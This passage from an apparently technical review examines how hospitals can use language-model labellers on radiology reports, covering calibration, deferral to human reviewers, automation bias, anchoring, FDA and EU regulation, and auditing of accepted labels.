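*Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the guarantee that the set of labels contains the right one at least 90% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. This guarantee requires the labelled and new reports to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source under the same conditions. Using the system at another hospital could break this assumption.

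The guarantee is an average over all reports, so a program could satisfy it for a finding with 5% prevalence by always returning the set "absent", which would miss every positive case. The guarantee also doesn't apply to the accepted labels alone. If half of the reports got sets of two labels that always included the right one, 20% of the single labels given to the other half could be wrong, and the sets would still include the right label for 90% of all reports.

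Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, tried to control the error rate among accepted phrases directly. They had GPT-4.1 and Llama-4-Maverick extract phrases from 100 chest X-ray reports and computed a confidence for each phrase from its token probabilities. They used half of the phrases to look for the lowest confidence threshold at which no more than a chosen share of accepted phrases were wrong, then tested that threshold on the other half.

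With a target of 5%, no threshold worked and both models had every phrase rejected. The results for a target of 10% were:

| | GPT-4.1 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases rejected | 59.3% | 19.6% |
| Errors if nearly all accepted | 19.8% | 15.1% |
| Errors among those accepted | 12.4% | 13.0% |

Both models had error rates above the 10% target on the test half, although the paper claims a guarantee. This is probably because the threshold only just met the target on the first half, which left no margin for chance. A stricter method would require the upper confidence limit of the error rate to be below 10%.

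When Shrestha and Kim set a threshold for each type of phrase, they had to reject every uncertain finding from both models. The thresholds for GPT-4.1's anatomy phrases and absent findings were above 99.9%, because the model gave probabilities near 100% to both wrong and right phrases.

In a second test, on drug labels, setting a separate threshold for each section also exposed problems that pooling had hidden. With all sections pooled, GPT-4.1 met a 5% target without having any extractions rejected. But in the section on use in children, only 74% of its extractions were correct, and no threshold met the target.

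### When the reviewer can be wrong

The cost rule assumed a perfect reviewer. Madras and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2017 with "learning to defer", which trains a model to predict whether it or the person will do better on each case. The quantity to minimise is the total of:

(1 − *s*) × model's loss + *s* × reviewer's loss

Here *s* is 1 if the program defers the case and 0 if it doesn't, and "loss" measures error. Ordinary deferral replaces the reviewer's loss with a fixed penalty. Madras and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent if the reviewer's loss is the same for every case, as with a reviewer who is never wrong.

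A model may be unsure about a rare skin cancer that lacks the usual dark colour, for example, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising it, deferring to the doctor makes the result worse.

Reviewer errors can move the thresholds a long way. If the reviewer in the pneumothorax example misses 10% of true cases but never raises a false alarm, the average loss from a review rises from 2 to 2 + 10*p*. The lower threshold barely changes, from 0.020 to 0.022, but the upper one falls from 0.80 to 0.40. Above 0.40, accepting "present" has a lower average loss than sending the report to a reviewer who might wrongly overrule it.

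Madras and colleagues tested their method with simulated decision-makers. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) later applied learning to defer to medicine in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, adding a measure of the model's uncertainty. Their method deferred 36% of patients when diagnosing pleural effusion from chest X-ray images, while learning to defer without the uncertainty measure deferred 69%. Both had an F1 of 0.96.

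Google DeepMind (2023) presented CoDoC, a system that learns when to rely on an existing image-reading model and when to defer to a clinician. In what the company called a hypothetical scenario, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% on a large set of British mammograms.

These results come mostly from images, where doctors and models can each see things the other misses. A person reading a plainly worded report is usually right, so learning to defer may help little for such reports. It could help more with hedged wording, on which experts disagree, but the program would need examples of reviewers' decisions and a better reference standard to judge them against.

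### When there is time for only some reviews

A threshold sends an unpredictable number of reports for review, but a department may have time to read only 50 a day. In that case, it has to rank the reports and work down the list until time runs out. Under the cost rule, it should start with the reports where a review saves the most per minute.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose a more general score:

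priority = risk of error × ease of correction × impact ÷ cost of review

The test used 720 synthetic answers about finance and science, half of them wrong, with time to review 20%. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by the full score both found about 40% of the wrong answers, close to the maximum possible with 144 reviews. But the full score selected about 102 errors that a reviewer could correct from the available evidence, compared with 43 for risk alone. Using the full score therefore left 72% of the wrong answers uncorrected, instead of 88%.

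The full score, however, left more of the severe errors unreviewed. When Park and colleagues weighted errors by severity, the full score raised the unreviewed share from 55% to 67%. They also set the values for ease of correction and impact by hand, and the benefit shrank or disappeared with some other values.

Ease of correction probably matters less for report labels than it did in this test, because a reviewer can correct most labels by reading the report, except where the wording is ambiguous. The impact of an error varies much more, since a missed pneumothorax is usually more urgent than a missed old rib fracture. A hospital with little time for review should give most weight to how serious each possible error would be.

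### Errors that no threshold catches

Suppose a labeller treats "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as a denial and gives "absent" a probability of 99%. It gives the same probability to thousands of correct labels. A program that uses only the probability cannot send the misclassified report to a person without also sending the reports with those correct labels.

*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in models that read brain scans rather than reports. Eight models looked for tumours or other gross abnormalities and stated their confidence. On images from patients treated for brain tumours, no confidence threshold kept the error rate among accepted answers to 5%, even when the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results. With a 10% limit, Gemma-4-12B's answers could be accepted for 24.4% of the images, and no other model's for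 more than 2.5%.

Gemma's average confidence was 96.9% when it correctly reported an abnormality and 97.0% when it wrongly reported one. With a 20% limit, accepting every positive answer regardless of confidence covered 52% of the images, while the best confidence threshold covered 48%.

Deferring uncertain cases can appear to make a model worse. In a study of intensive-care records and X-ray images, Lechuga López and colleagues measured AUROC as the program deferred a growing number of uncertain cases. Their main model's AUROC was 0.739 without deferral and averaged 0.705 across deferral rates. The average was still 0.705 after temperature scaling.

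The researchers attribute the drop to overconfidence about rare conditions, but part of it may come from the measure, because deferring uncertain cases can leave very few patients with the condition, which makes AUROC unstable. Giving rare positive cases more weight in training raised the average to 0.764 but worsened the ordinary ECE from 0.021 to 0.049, so ECE was a poor guide to which model would defer well.

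People can still find confident errors by reading accepted reports at random, but they have to read many reports when errors are rare. Among the 900 reports that the hypothetical labeller gave a 2% probability of pneumothorax, a reviewer would have to read about 50 to find one missed case.

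## Does human review catch the errors that matter?

Human review catches false alarms fairly well if someone reads the flagged reports. It is much less reliable when the model confidently but wrongly labels a finding "absent". In most designs nobody reads that report, and a person who does may accept the wrong label. Most of the controlled evidence comes from doctors interpreting images or diagnosing patients, which is harder than checking a label against a written report.

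### The case for review

A hospital that automatically accepts labels relies on probabilities that are often wrong. Correcting these probabilities for a rare finding can take thousands of expert labels, whereas a person who reads the report doesn't need the probability. The harm from a missed finding can also far outweigh the burden of a review. With the earlier weights for pneumothorax (100 for a miss and 2 for a review), correcting one miss offsets 50 reviews.

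Reviewers can also check the scan or earlier reports. If the findings put a mass in the left lung and the conclusion puts it in the right, a reviewer can't tell from the text which is correct, but a radiologist can open the scan. If the only comment on the heart is "heart size unchanged", a reviewer may be able to find the size in the previous report.

In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026), 17 chest radiologists compared model-made report labels with the images. They saw each X-ray and its labels, but not the report. Three radiologists checked each of 1,000 X-rays, and for 619 X-rays, the majority of the three did not fully agree with the labels.

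The models did not necessarily misread 62% of the reports. One doubtful finding was enough to reject a whole list, and the researchers counted "agree mostly" as disagreement. They also deliberately included many X-rays with several findings. Some of the disagreements must have been with the radiologist who wrote the report, not with the model. A report label should record what the radiologist wrote, so a reviewer who consults the image needs to record labelling errors and reporting errors separately.

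When a label affects a patient's care, someone must also be accountable for it, which means being able to explain and correct it. Naming a reviewer helps only if that person has time to read the report and permission to change the label. Even then, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, warns that over-reliance on automated systems can weaken people's ability to oversee them.

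### The case for leaving labels unreviewed

The Munich archive contained 2,186,982 reports. At two minutes each, reading them would take one person about 73,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work. Two minutes may be an overestimate, because when Wang and colleagues timed three radiologists checking reports for errors, the radiologists averaged between 56 and 68 seconds per report. At that speed, reading the archive would still take 34,000 to 41,000 hours.

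Most of that effort would go into labels that nobody uses. The patients in an old archive have already been treated, and a researcher who later wants to study rib fractures can check the rib fracture reports at that point.

Research can also tolerate some wrong labels, depending on what the labels are for. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) examined the use of a language model's labels to test a model that reads images. When a finding is rare, the language model's false positives distort the test results more than its misses do.

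Suppose that 100 of 10,000 X-rays show a finding. A labeller detects 95 of them and wrongly labels 2% of the other 9,900 as positive, which adds 198 false positives. A perfect image model would match only 95 of the 293 positive labels, so its measured recall would be 32%. Checking those 293 reports would take about ten hours and remove the false positives. In this case, the researchers need to review only the positive labels in their test set.

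Another argument against review is that people miss errors too. Wang and colleagues gave their three radiologists 300 reports containing 335 known errors. The radiologists found and correctly categorised 67%, 53% and 45% of them, in order of experience, while the language model Qwen3 did so for 96%. These figures overstate how many errors the radiologists missed, because errors they spotted but put in the wrong category counted as failures. Searching a whole report for any error is also harder than checking whether one label is right. Even so, a hospital can't assume that a person who has read a report has caught every error in it.

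### The guided deferral pilot

Strong and colleagues tested whether their model's written reasons help people with the cases that the program defers. The 20 participants were researchers with biomedical backgrounds who did not specialise in spinal disorders. Each judged the 30 most uncertain of the 540 test labels (about 5%), which came from spinal MRI reports and were shown in random order. They first read clinical background, saw examples of the model's predictions, and learned how well it had done on a separate set of reports.

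For each label, participants read the report and answered before seeing the model's guidance. If their answer matched the model's, they moved on. If not, they saw the guidance, with its reasons for and against, and could change or keep their answer.

All 20 participants became more accurate with the guidance. On average, they were more accurate than the model and than they had been alone. Whether they changed their answers depended on whether the model was right, so they weren't simply deferring to it. Both results were statistically significant (p < 0.01).

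Under this design, however, the guidance could never correct an error that the participant and the model shared. There were only two possible answers, so if both were wrong, they agreed, and the participant moved on. Suppose that both are right on 15 of the 30 labels, only the participant is right on five, only the model is right on six, and both are wrong on four. The participant starts with 20 right answers and could reach 26 by using the guidance perfectly, but the last four would stay wrong.

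The pilot also can't separate the effect of seeing the model's reasons from the effect of seeing its answer. On a yes-or-no question, a reviewer who learns that the model disagrees also learns its answer. Some of the improvement may have come from knowing the model's answer alone, or from a second look at the report. Testing this would require one group that saw only the answer and another that also saw the reasons.

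The result may also apply less to specialists, who would probably have made fewer mistakes to begin with and so had less room to improve. Participants saw only the most uncertain labels, so the pilot did not test human review of confident errors, which the program would have accepted without showing them to anyone.

Answering before seeing the model's opinion may have protected the participants, and a reviewer who receives the report and the guidance together would not have that protection. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants also judged X-ray images before seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct feedback and fell by 4.8 points after wrong feedback, or 9.6 points for students. If these figures carried over, advice on deferred labels would help on average as long as it was right more than about 26% of the time,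 or 42% for students.

### When the model abstains

Calculations of how much deferral helps usually assume that people judge the deferred cases as they would without a model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*. The clinicians used hospital patients' histories, examinations, laboratory results and chest X-rays to work out why the patients were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none.

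Each clinician judged three patients without a model and then six with one. A random half of the clinicians saw all of the model's predictions. For the others, the researchers hid 28 predictions that were nearly all wrong and replaced them with the message "the model defers to you". The table shows how clinicians did on those 28 conditions:

| | No model | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
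|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| False-positive diagnoses | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions restored most of the lost accuracy but changed the type of error. Clinicians who saw the deferral message raised fewer false alarms and missed more disease than clinicians with no model. Missed treatments rose from 31% to 42%, a statistically significant increase. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but this increase was not statistically significant, so the study is only weak evidence that deferral makes doctors miss diagnoses.

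It is also unclear how much of the rise came from the message, because missed treatments were almost as common among clinicians who saw the wrong predictions. Everyone first judged the three patients without a model, so tiredness or another effect of the order may have contributed in both groups.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest several explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to correctly answer a question about its meaning before continuing. The diagnoses the model scored may have come to mind more easily than the one it left out. Clinicians also rated these cases as slightly harder, and the difficulty may have led them to reason more slowly, which some research links to more errors.

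The same thing could happen with report labels. If a form shows 12 completed labels and leaves pneumothorax blank, a hurried reviewer might treat the blank as "not present". The risk is probably smaller than in Jabbour and colleagues' study, because the reviewer can look for the answer in the report. A form could reduce it further by requiring an explicit answer for the blank finding and hiding the other labels until the reviewer gives one.

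### Automation bias among radiologists

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when there is good evidence that it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They rated each image on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

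| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was correct | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm from a wrong suggestion because they compare it with a correct suggestion, which presumably helped some of the radiologists, rather than with no suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, since the system was simulated.

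AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham in which ten readers interpreted 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with commercial software that marked suspicious areas. When the software failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (recall) fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these images.

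By contrast, on normal mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, readers did better with its help. Their specificity, the share of normal cases they correctly cleared, was 21% without the software and 39% with it. The readers seem to have been good at dismissing a mark they could inspect, but less likely to search unmarked areas.

Other studies have found that false alarms do mislead people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating of suspicion in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, too, seeing wrong predictions mainly increased false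 positives.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* studied second readers who saw an earlier opinion on a mammogram. When that opinion was wrong, their odds of reaching the right final decision were about twice as high if it came from an AI as if it came from a person. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms as a first reader.

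None of these experiments used report labels. Automation bias should be weaker when the reviewer can find the sentence "No pneumothorax" in the report and compare it with the label. It could be just as strong when the wording is hedged and doesn't make clear whether the finding is present. Guided deferral might increase the bias, because a model's fluent writing could make its answer seem more certain than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises this concern, but none of the studies it reviewed had tested it.

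### When the answer key starts with the model's answers

Anchoring, the tendency of people's answers to shift towards the first answer they see, is a related problem in studies that measure accuracy. In the archive study by Puttkammer and colleagues, trainee radiologists corrected the model's output, and the corrected output served as the reference standard. Any wrong field that a trainee accepted therefore counted as correct.

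Nobody knows how many such fields there were. The trainees edited 2,791 of the 24,638 fields, which gives an apparent accuracy of 88.7%. If every edit corrected a real error and the trainees caught two thirds of all the errors, about 4,190 fields were wrong and the true accuracy was 83%. If they caught half, it was 77%. But some edits may only have changed the wording, which would make 88.7% too low.

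This kind of reference standard also favours the model that produced the first draft. When a sentence has two defensible labels, a trainee will probably keep the draft label, and a second model that chose the other would be marked wrong.

Counting the corrections doesn't show how strong the anchoring was. *ROBoto2* (2025), which describes a tool for assessing the quality of clinical trials, acknowledges that its developers can count the changes experts make to the model's output but can't rule out that the output influenced the experts. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students corrected many of the labels that a model suggested for tweets. This is more reassuring because it shows that they didn't accept every suggestion, but they may still have missed many errors.

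Using several reviewers doesn't solve the problem if they all see the same suggestion. Wei and colleagues argue that a model's suggestions shouldn't reduce accuracy, because three radiologists verify each X-ray. The radiologists couldn't see one another's answers, but all three saw the model's list, so it could have biased them in the same way. The final benchmark contains only X-rays for which at least two of the three chose "agree all". That makes its labels more reliable, but it excludes every case where the majority found fault with the model's list.

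The surest way to avoid anchoring is to have people label some reports without seeing a model's answer. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026), a trainee radiologist labeled 100 random chest CT reports for 18 findings, working from the report text. A senior radiologist then reviewed the labels and could have anchored on the trainee's answers. Comparing the trainee's 1,800 labels with a model's can reveal errors that someone correcting the model might have accepted. A hospital could also measure anchoring directly by inserting known errors into the model's output and counting how many the reviewers correct.

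### Which labels should people review?

The invented pneumothorax labeller shows what each choice would catch. It labelled 100 of 1,000 reports "present", of which 68 were false alarms, and missed 18 of the 50 true cases. The table assumes two minutes per report and a reviewer who never makes a mistake:

| Labels that people review | Reports read | Time | False alarms left | Missed cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
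| None | 0 | 0 hours | 68 | 18 |
| Deferred (the 60 reports at 65%) | 60 | 2 hours | 20 | 18 |
| All "present" labels | 100 | 3.3 hours | 0 | 18 |
| Every label | 1,000 | 33 hours | 0 | 0 |

Reviewing only the "present" labels takes little work when a finding is rare, and it makes the positive labels trustworthy. That suits a researcher who is collecting confirmed cases. But it can't catch cases the model missed, so it's a poor safeguard for urgent findings.

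Reviewing deferred labels can catch both missed cases and false alarms, provided that the model gave those labels low confidence. Here, review leaves all 18 missed cases and 20 false alarms uncorrected because the model labelled them with high confidence. If a model gave some of the missed cases a probability of 30%, those cases would go to a person for review.

Reviewers' mistakes reduce the advantage of checking every label. Suppose reviewers correct 90% of false alarms and half of missed cases, but wrongly change 1% of correct labels. Reviewing all 1,000 reports would leave about seven false alarms and nine missed cases and add nine new errors, for a total of 25. Reviewing only the "present" labels would also leave about 25 errors, with a tenth of the work.

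A miss is more serious than a false alarm, though. Reading the other 900 reports would prevent nine misses and create about nine false alarms. With the earlier costs of 100 for a miss and 10 for a false alarm, the benefit would be about 810, less than the 1,800 cost of the reading. Reading them would be worthwhile for a hospital that considered a missed pneumothorax three times as costly.

Reviewers sometimes overrule a model that is right. For the conditions that Jabbour and colleagues never hid, clinicians made the correct diagnosis 80% of the time without the model and 86% of the time when they saw its predictions. The model alone was right 91% of the time.

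Another way to find confident errors is to run a second labeller and review the reports where the two disagree. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* did this with GPT-5.4 and the existing labels of CT-RATE, a collection of chest CT scans and reports. For each of the findings with the lowest agreement, a radiologist judged up to 50 disagreements in each direction. This method can expose a missed finding even if the first labeller gave it a probability of only 2%. It also shows the reviewer two conflicting labels instead of a single suggestion to accept. But it misses errors that both labellers make, such as reading "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as a denial. To find those, a person would also have to check some of the labels on which both agree, for example in a random audit.

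Puttkammer and colleagues propose human review of the reports whose model output is least similar in meaning to the original text. In their test, all 11 reports with invented content were among the 30% with the lowest similarity scores. But those scores compared the output with the trainees' corrected version, so the trainees would have lowered the score themselves by deleting an invented statement. A new report has no corrected version, so the method still has to be tested by comparing the output with the original report. Even if it worked equally well, people would have to review more than 600,000 reports to cover the lowest-scoring 30% of the Munich archive.

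## What should be in place before a labeller is used on patients?

Before labels affect patients' care, a hospital needs to know whether its labeller legally counts as a medical device. It also needs evidence from its own recent reports that the labels and probabilities are good enough. Regulators have answered the legal question in some detail, but neither the main US guidance nor the European Union's article on human oversight sets a standard for calibration. Each hospital therefore has to set its own standard and keep checking that its labeller meets it.

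### Research use and patient care

If a researcher uses a label to count old rib fractures, a mistake makes the count less accurate. The same label becomes part of a patient's care if it triggers an alert, puts the patient on a follow-up list or moves a report up a queue. The software may be identical in both cases, so the hospital has to distinguish research from patient care by how the label is used, not by which model produced it.

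A labeller meant for research can easily end up being used on patients by accident. Suppose that researchers label an archive for a study of lung nodules and notice 40 patients who never had the second scan their radiologist recommended. Someone will rightly want to call them, but a person should read those 40 reports first. Nobody should assume that the other patients are fine, because a labeller that is good enough for the study may still have missed many nodules.

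### When the FDA treats a labeller as a device

In the United States, software intended for diagnosing or treating patients is generally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency reissued on 29 January, explains the four conditions for the exemption:

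1. The software doesn't process medical images or signals such as an ECG trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

A labeller that reads only text doesn't process images, and the FDA counts a radiology report as medical information. What usually decides the matter is whether the software directs the clinician, and whether the clinician has the time and information to check it. The FDA's own examples of software that works from a radiologist's findings fall on both sides:

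| What the software does | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Finds low bone density and small neck fractures in a report and lists follow-up options | Not a device, if the clinician can review the basis |
| Drafts a summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation for a professional to revise and finalise | No enforcement, if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate |
| Lists follow-up options after a mammogram without disclosing what it took from the report | Device |
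| Uses a head CT report to indicate whether to start a stroke drug | Device |
| Uses reported findings to indicate whether to transfer a stroke patient | Device |

None of these is a plain label such as "pneumothorax: present", so hospitals have to reason by analogy. The closest example is software that detects a life-threatening condition from patient information and sends an alert, which the FDA treats as a device. A pneumothorax alert would probably count as a device too. A weekly list of patients with lung nodules might not, because a clinician has time to read each report. Labels used only for research probably fall outside the definition of a device, because they are not intended to guide a patient's care.

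The FDA gives automation bias as a reason for treating urgent uses differently. Automation bias includes errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the software didn't prompt them. A labeller that wrongly marks a finding "absent" with high confidence would cause this kind of error.

The mammogram example shows how much a developer has to disclose. The imagined developer trained the software on 100,000 cases from ten sites and described its purpose and intended users. The software is still a device, because the clinician can't see which information it used, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or what most influenced the recommendation. A labeller could help by quoting the sentence each label is based on. Describing the training data is harder if the labeller runs on a general-purpose model whose developer hasn't published those details.

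The January 2026 guidance is looser than the 2022 version. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, that the FDA would previously have regulated software that drafts a summary with a diagnostic recommendation. He thinks the change "opens the door for many LLM use cases", but warns that a clinician may not catch a wrong recommendation. FDA staff explained at a March meeting that the agency now considers time pressure only when judging whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation (transcript in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026)). This doesn't make urgent alerts exempt, because software must meet all four conditions for exemption.

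The guidance, which isn't binding, recommends that developers explain how they validated the software and that the output identify missing or unexpected data. But a developer could follow both recommendations and still display a probability of 95% for labels that are right half the time.

### The European rules

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) also defines a medical device by its intended purpose, such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. It has no exemption for software whose recommendations a clinician can review, so a follow-up list could be a device in the EU even if it isn't one in the United States.

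The EU's AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need an assessment by an outside body. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these requirements until 2 August 2028 for medical devices and 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses. That list includes emergency patient triage, so the earlier date may apply to a labeller that decides which emergency patients doctors see first.

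A system already in use on the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing its language model might count as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Article 14 covers human oversight. The text from before the July amendments, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires developers to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets its overseers understand its limits, watch for unexpected performance and remain aware of automation bias. The article does not require calibrated probabilities.

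Awareness of automation bias may also not help much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on developers neglects two causes of the bias, the design of the system and the context in which people use it. For example, a warning won't fix a form whose blank fields look like "absent" labels.

### What regulators haven't settled

The rules for generative AI in medical devices could change soon. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on the subject in August. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the paper consists largely of 26 questions for the public and is neither draft nor final guidance. According to the law firm Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, the agency is considering stricter expectations for devices that are more autonomous or matter more clinically. It also suggests that manufacturers may have to monitor both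 their product and the general-purpose model it is built on.

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice. One dispute is about who should be responsible when a device performs badly. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, describes lobbying by groups representing hospitals and doctors. They want the developer to be responsible, arguing that it is best equipped to evaluate the tool. That is reasonable for a product's general safety, but a developer can't know how one hospital's radiologists hedge, or how many of its reports describe a pneumothorax, unless the hospital provides the data.

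The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify EU medical device rules and amend the AI Act's list of product laws, which could change how the Act applies to devices.

### Reporting standards and professional guidance

Two checklists help hospitals judge published studies. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, list 19 main items and 50 subitems that researchers should report. Of these, 14 main items and 32 subitems apply to every type of study. They emphasise transparency, human oversight and performance on the specific task. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models* introduces REFINE, a checklist for medical research that includes imaging. It addresses details that older checklists mostly leave out, such as the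 prompting strategy, the cut-off date of the training data and the temperature setting.

These details matter because a hospital can't reproduce a result without the prompt and model version. But a reporting checklist doesn't set a minimum standard for performance, so researchers could complete every item for a labeller with terrible calibration.

Guidance from radiology societies deals more with the procedures around the software. The five-society statement on AI tools covers monitoring as well as purchase. The American College of Radiology's document on communicating findings is relevant to automatic alerts, because a labeller processes a report only after a radiologist has seen the finding and written it down. An alert can catch cases where the radiologist's message didn't get through, but it shouldn't replace the radiologist's phone call.

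### A test on critical findings

Talati, Zambrano Chaves and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of alert in *Out-of-the-Box Large Language Models for Detecting and Classifying Critical Findings*. They asked GPT-4 and the much smaller Mistral-7B to list critical findings and sort them into three groups: true critical findings, those that were already known or expected, and those that were equivocal. The distinction is useful because an alert about a collapsed lung that doctors are already treating wastes their time. The prompt contained five worked examples and asked for explanations. The table shows the results on 123 reports:

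| Type of finding | GPT-4 precision | GPT-4 recall | Mistral precision | Mistral recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 90.1% | 86.9% | 75.6% | 77.4% |
| Known or expected | 80.9% | 85.0% | 34.1% | 70.0% |
| Equivocal | 80.5% | 94.3% | 41.3% | 74.3% |

The researchers had tuned the prompt on GPT-4, which may explain part of the gap. On 180 chest X-ray reports from another source, GPT-4 found 98.3% of the true critical findings, but its precision fell to 82.6%.

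Two of the 125 reports intended for the test set triggered a content filter and were left out. In daily use, a hospital would need to send blocked reports to a person, since they look the same as reports with nothing to flag.

Precision would probably be much lower on ordinary reports. The researchers found their reports by searching for 210 critical terms, which matched 2,715 of 440,537 reports. If 300 of 100,000 ordinary reports contained a true critical finding, a labeller that found 87% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise 261 correct flags and 997 false ones. Only about one flag in five would be right.

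Because the study used old reports and nobody received an alert, it can't show whether alerts reach clinicians sooner than a phone call, who should review them, or whether patients benefit.

### Testing on recent local reports

The hospital should start with a random sample of its own recent reports, from every site and type of scan the labeller will cover. Experts should label them without seeing the model's answers. Old or public reports are a poor substitute, because wording and templates change and the model may have been trained on the public ones.

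For each finding, the hospital then needs to know how many cases the labeller missed, how many false alarms it raised, and how often its labels were right at each level of probability. Even a labeller calibrated elsewhere needs this check, because the finding may be rarer at this hospital. If the hospital recalibrates the probabilities, it should test the new ones on reports it didn't use for the recalibration.

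A labeller needs more than good calibration before it is used on patients. Tang and Chen cut the calibration error of a model that reads images by up to a factor of ten, but its predictions were only about as accurate as before. They state that the better calibration isn't evidence of clinical readiness.

The hospital should decide before the test what result would be good enough. Otherwise, it may be tempted to accept whatever miss rate the test finds, such as 12%.

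### Running it silently

In a silent trial, the labeller runs on new reports as they arrive, but clinicians don't see its output. This exposes problems that don't show up in a cleaned-up set of old reports, such as drafts that a radiologist later corrects, missing sections, failed outputs and delays.

A silent trial also shows how much work the flags would create. At a hospital with 1,000 chest X-ray reports a week, the invented pneumothorax labeller would flag 100, 32 of them correctly. Reading the flagged reports would take 3.3 hours a week. Nobody would notice the cases the labeller missed unless someone read a sample of the unflagged reports.

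For urgent findings, the hospital should also count how many correct flags would have given the clinicians new information. If the radiologist had already phoned them about all 32 true cases the labeller found, the alerts would have added nothing that week. If the trial reveals an urgent finding that nobody has acted on, staff have to contact the clinicians even though the trial is silent, so the hospital needs to decide in advance who will do that.

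### Fixing the model and the prompt

The test results apply only to the exact system the hospital tested, because even swapping two sentences in a prompt can multiply the false alarms. The hospital should record the model version, the prompt, any worked examples, the temperature, the calibration formula and the thresholds, and keep them unchanged.

This is easier with an open-weight model on the hospital's own computers. With a hosted model, the contract should guarantee a named version and enough notice before the provider withdraws it.

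When an update is unavoidable, the hospital can run both versions on the same reports and have experts read the ones where the labels differ. Suppose the versions disagree about pneumothorax in 20 of 1,000 reports, and the old version is right in 12 and the new one in 8. The new version is then less accurate by 0.4 percentage points. If ten of its 12 errors on these reports are missed cases, the hospital shouldn't switch, even though the difference in accuracy is small. Experts also need to check some labels on which both versions agree.

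### Auditing accepted labels

Once the labeller is in use, people should regularly check a random sample of the labels that the program accepted without review. If they check 300 and find no errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, because if 1% of accepted labels were wrong, the chance of finding no errors would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. In general, when a sample of *n* labels contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

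| Errors found in 300 labels | Error rate in the sample | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

Lower limits require much more checking. To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, people would have to check 3,000 labels without finding an error, which would take 100 hours at two minutes per label. The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only half, an audit of 300 labels that finds no errors shows only that the error rate is below about 2%.

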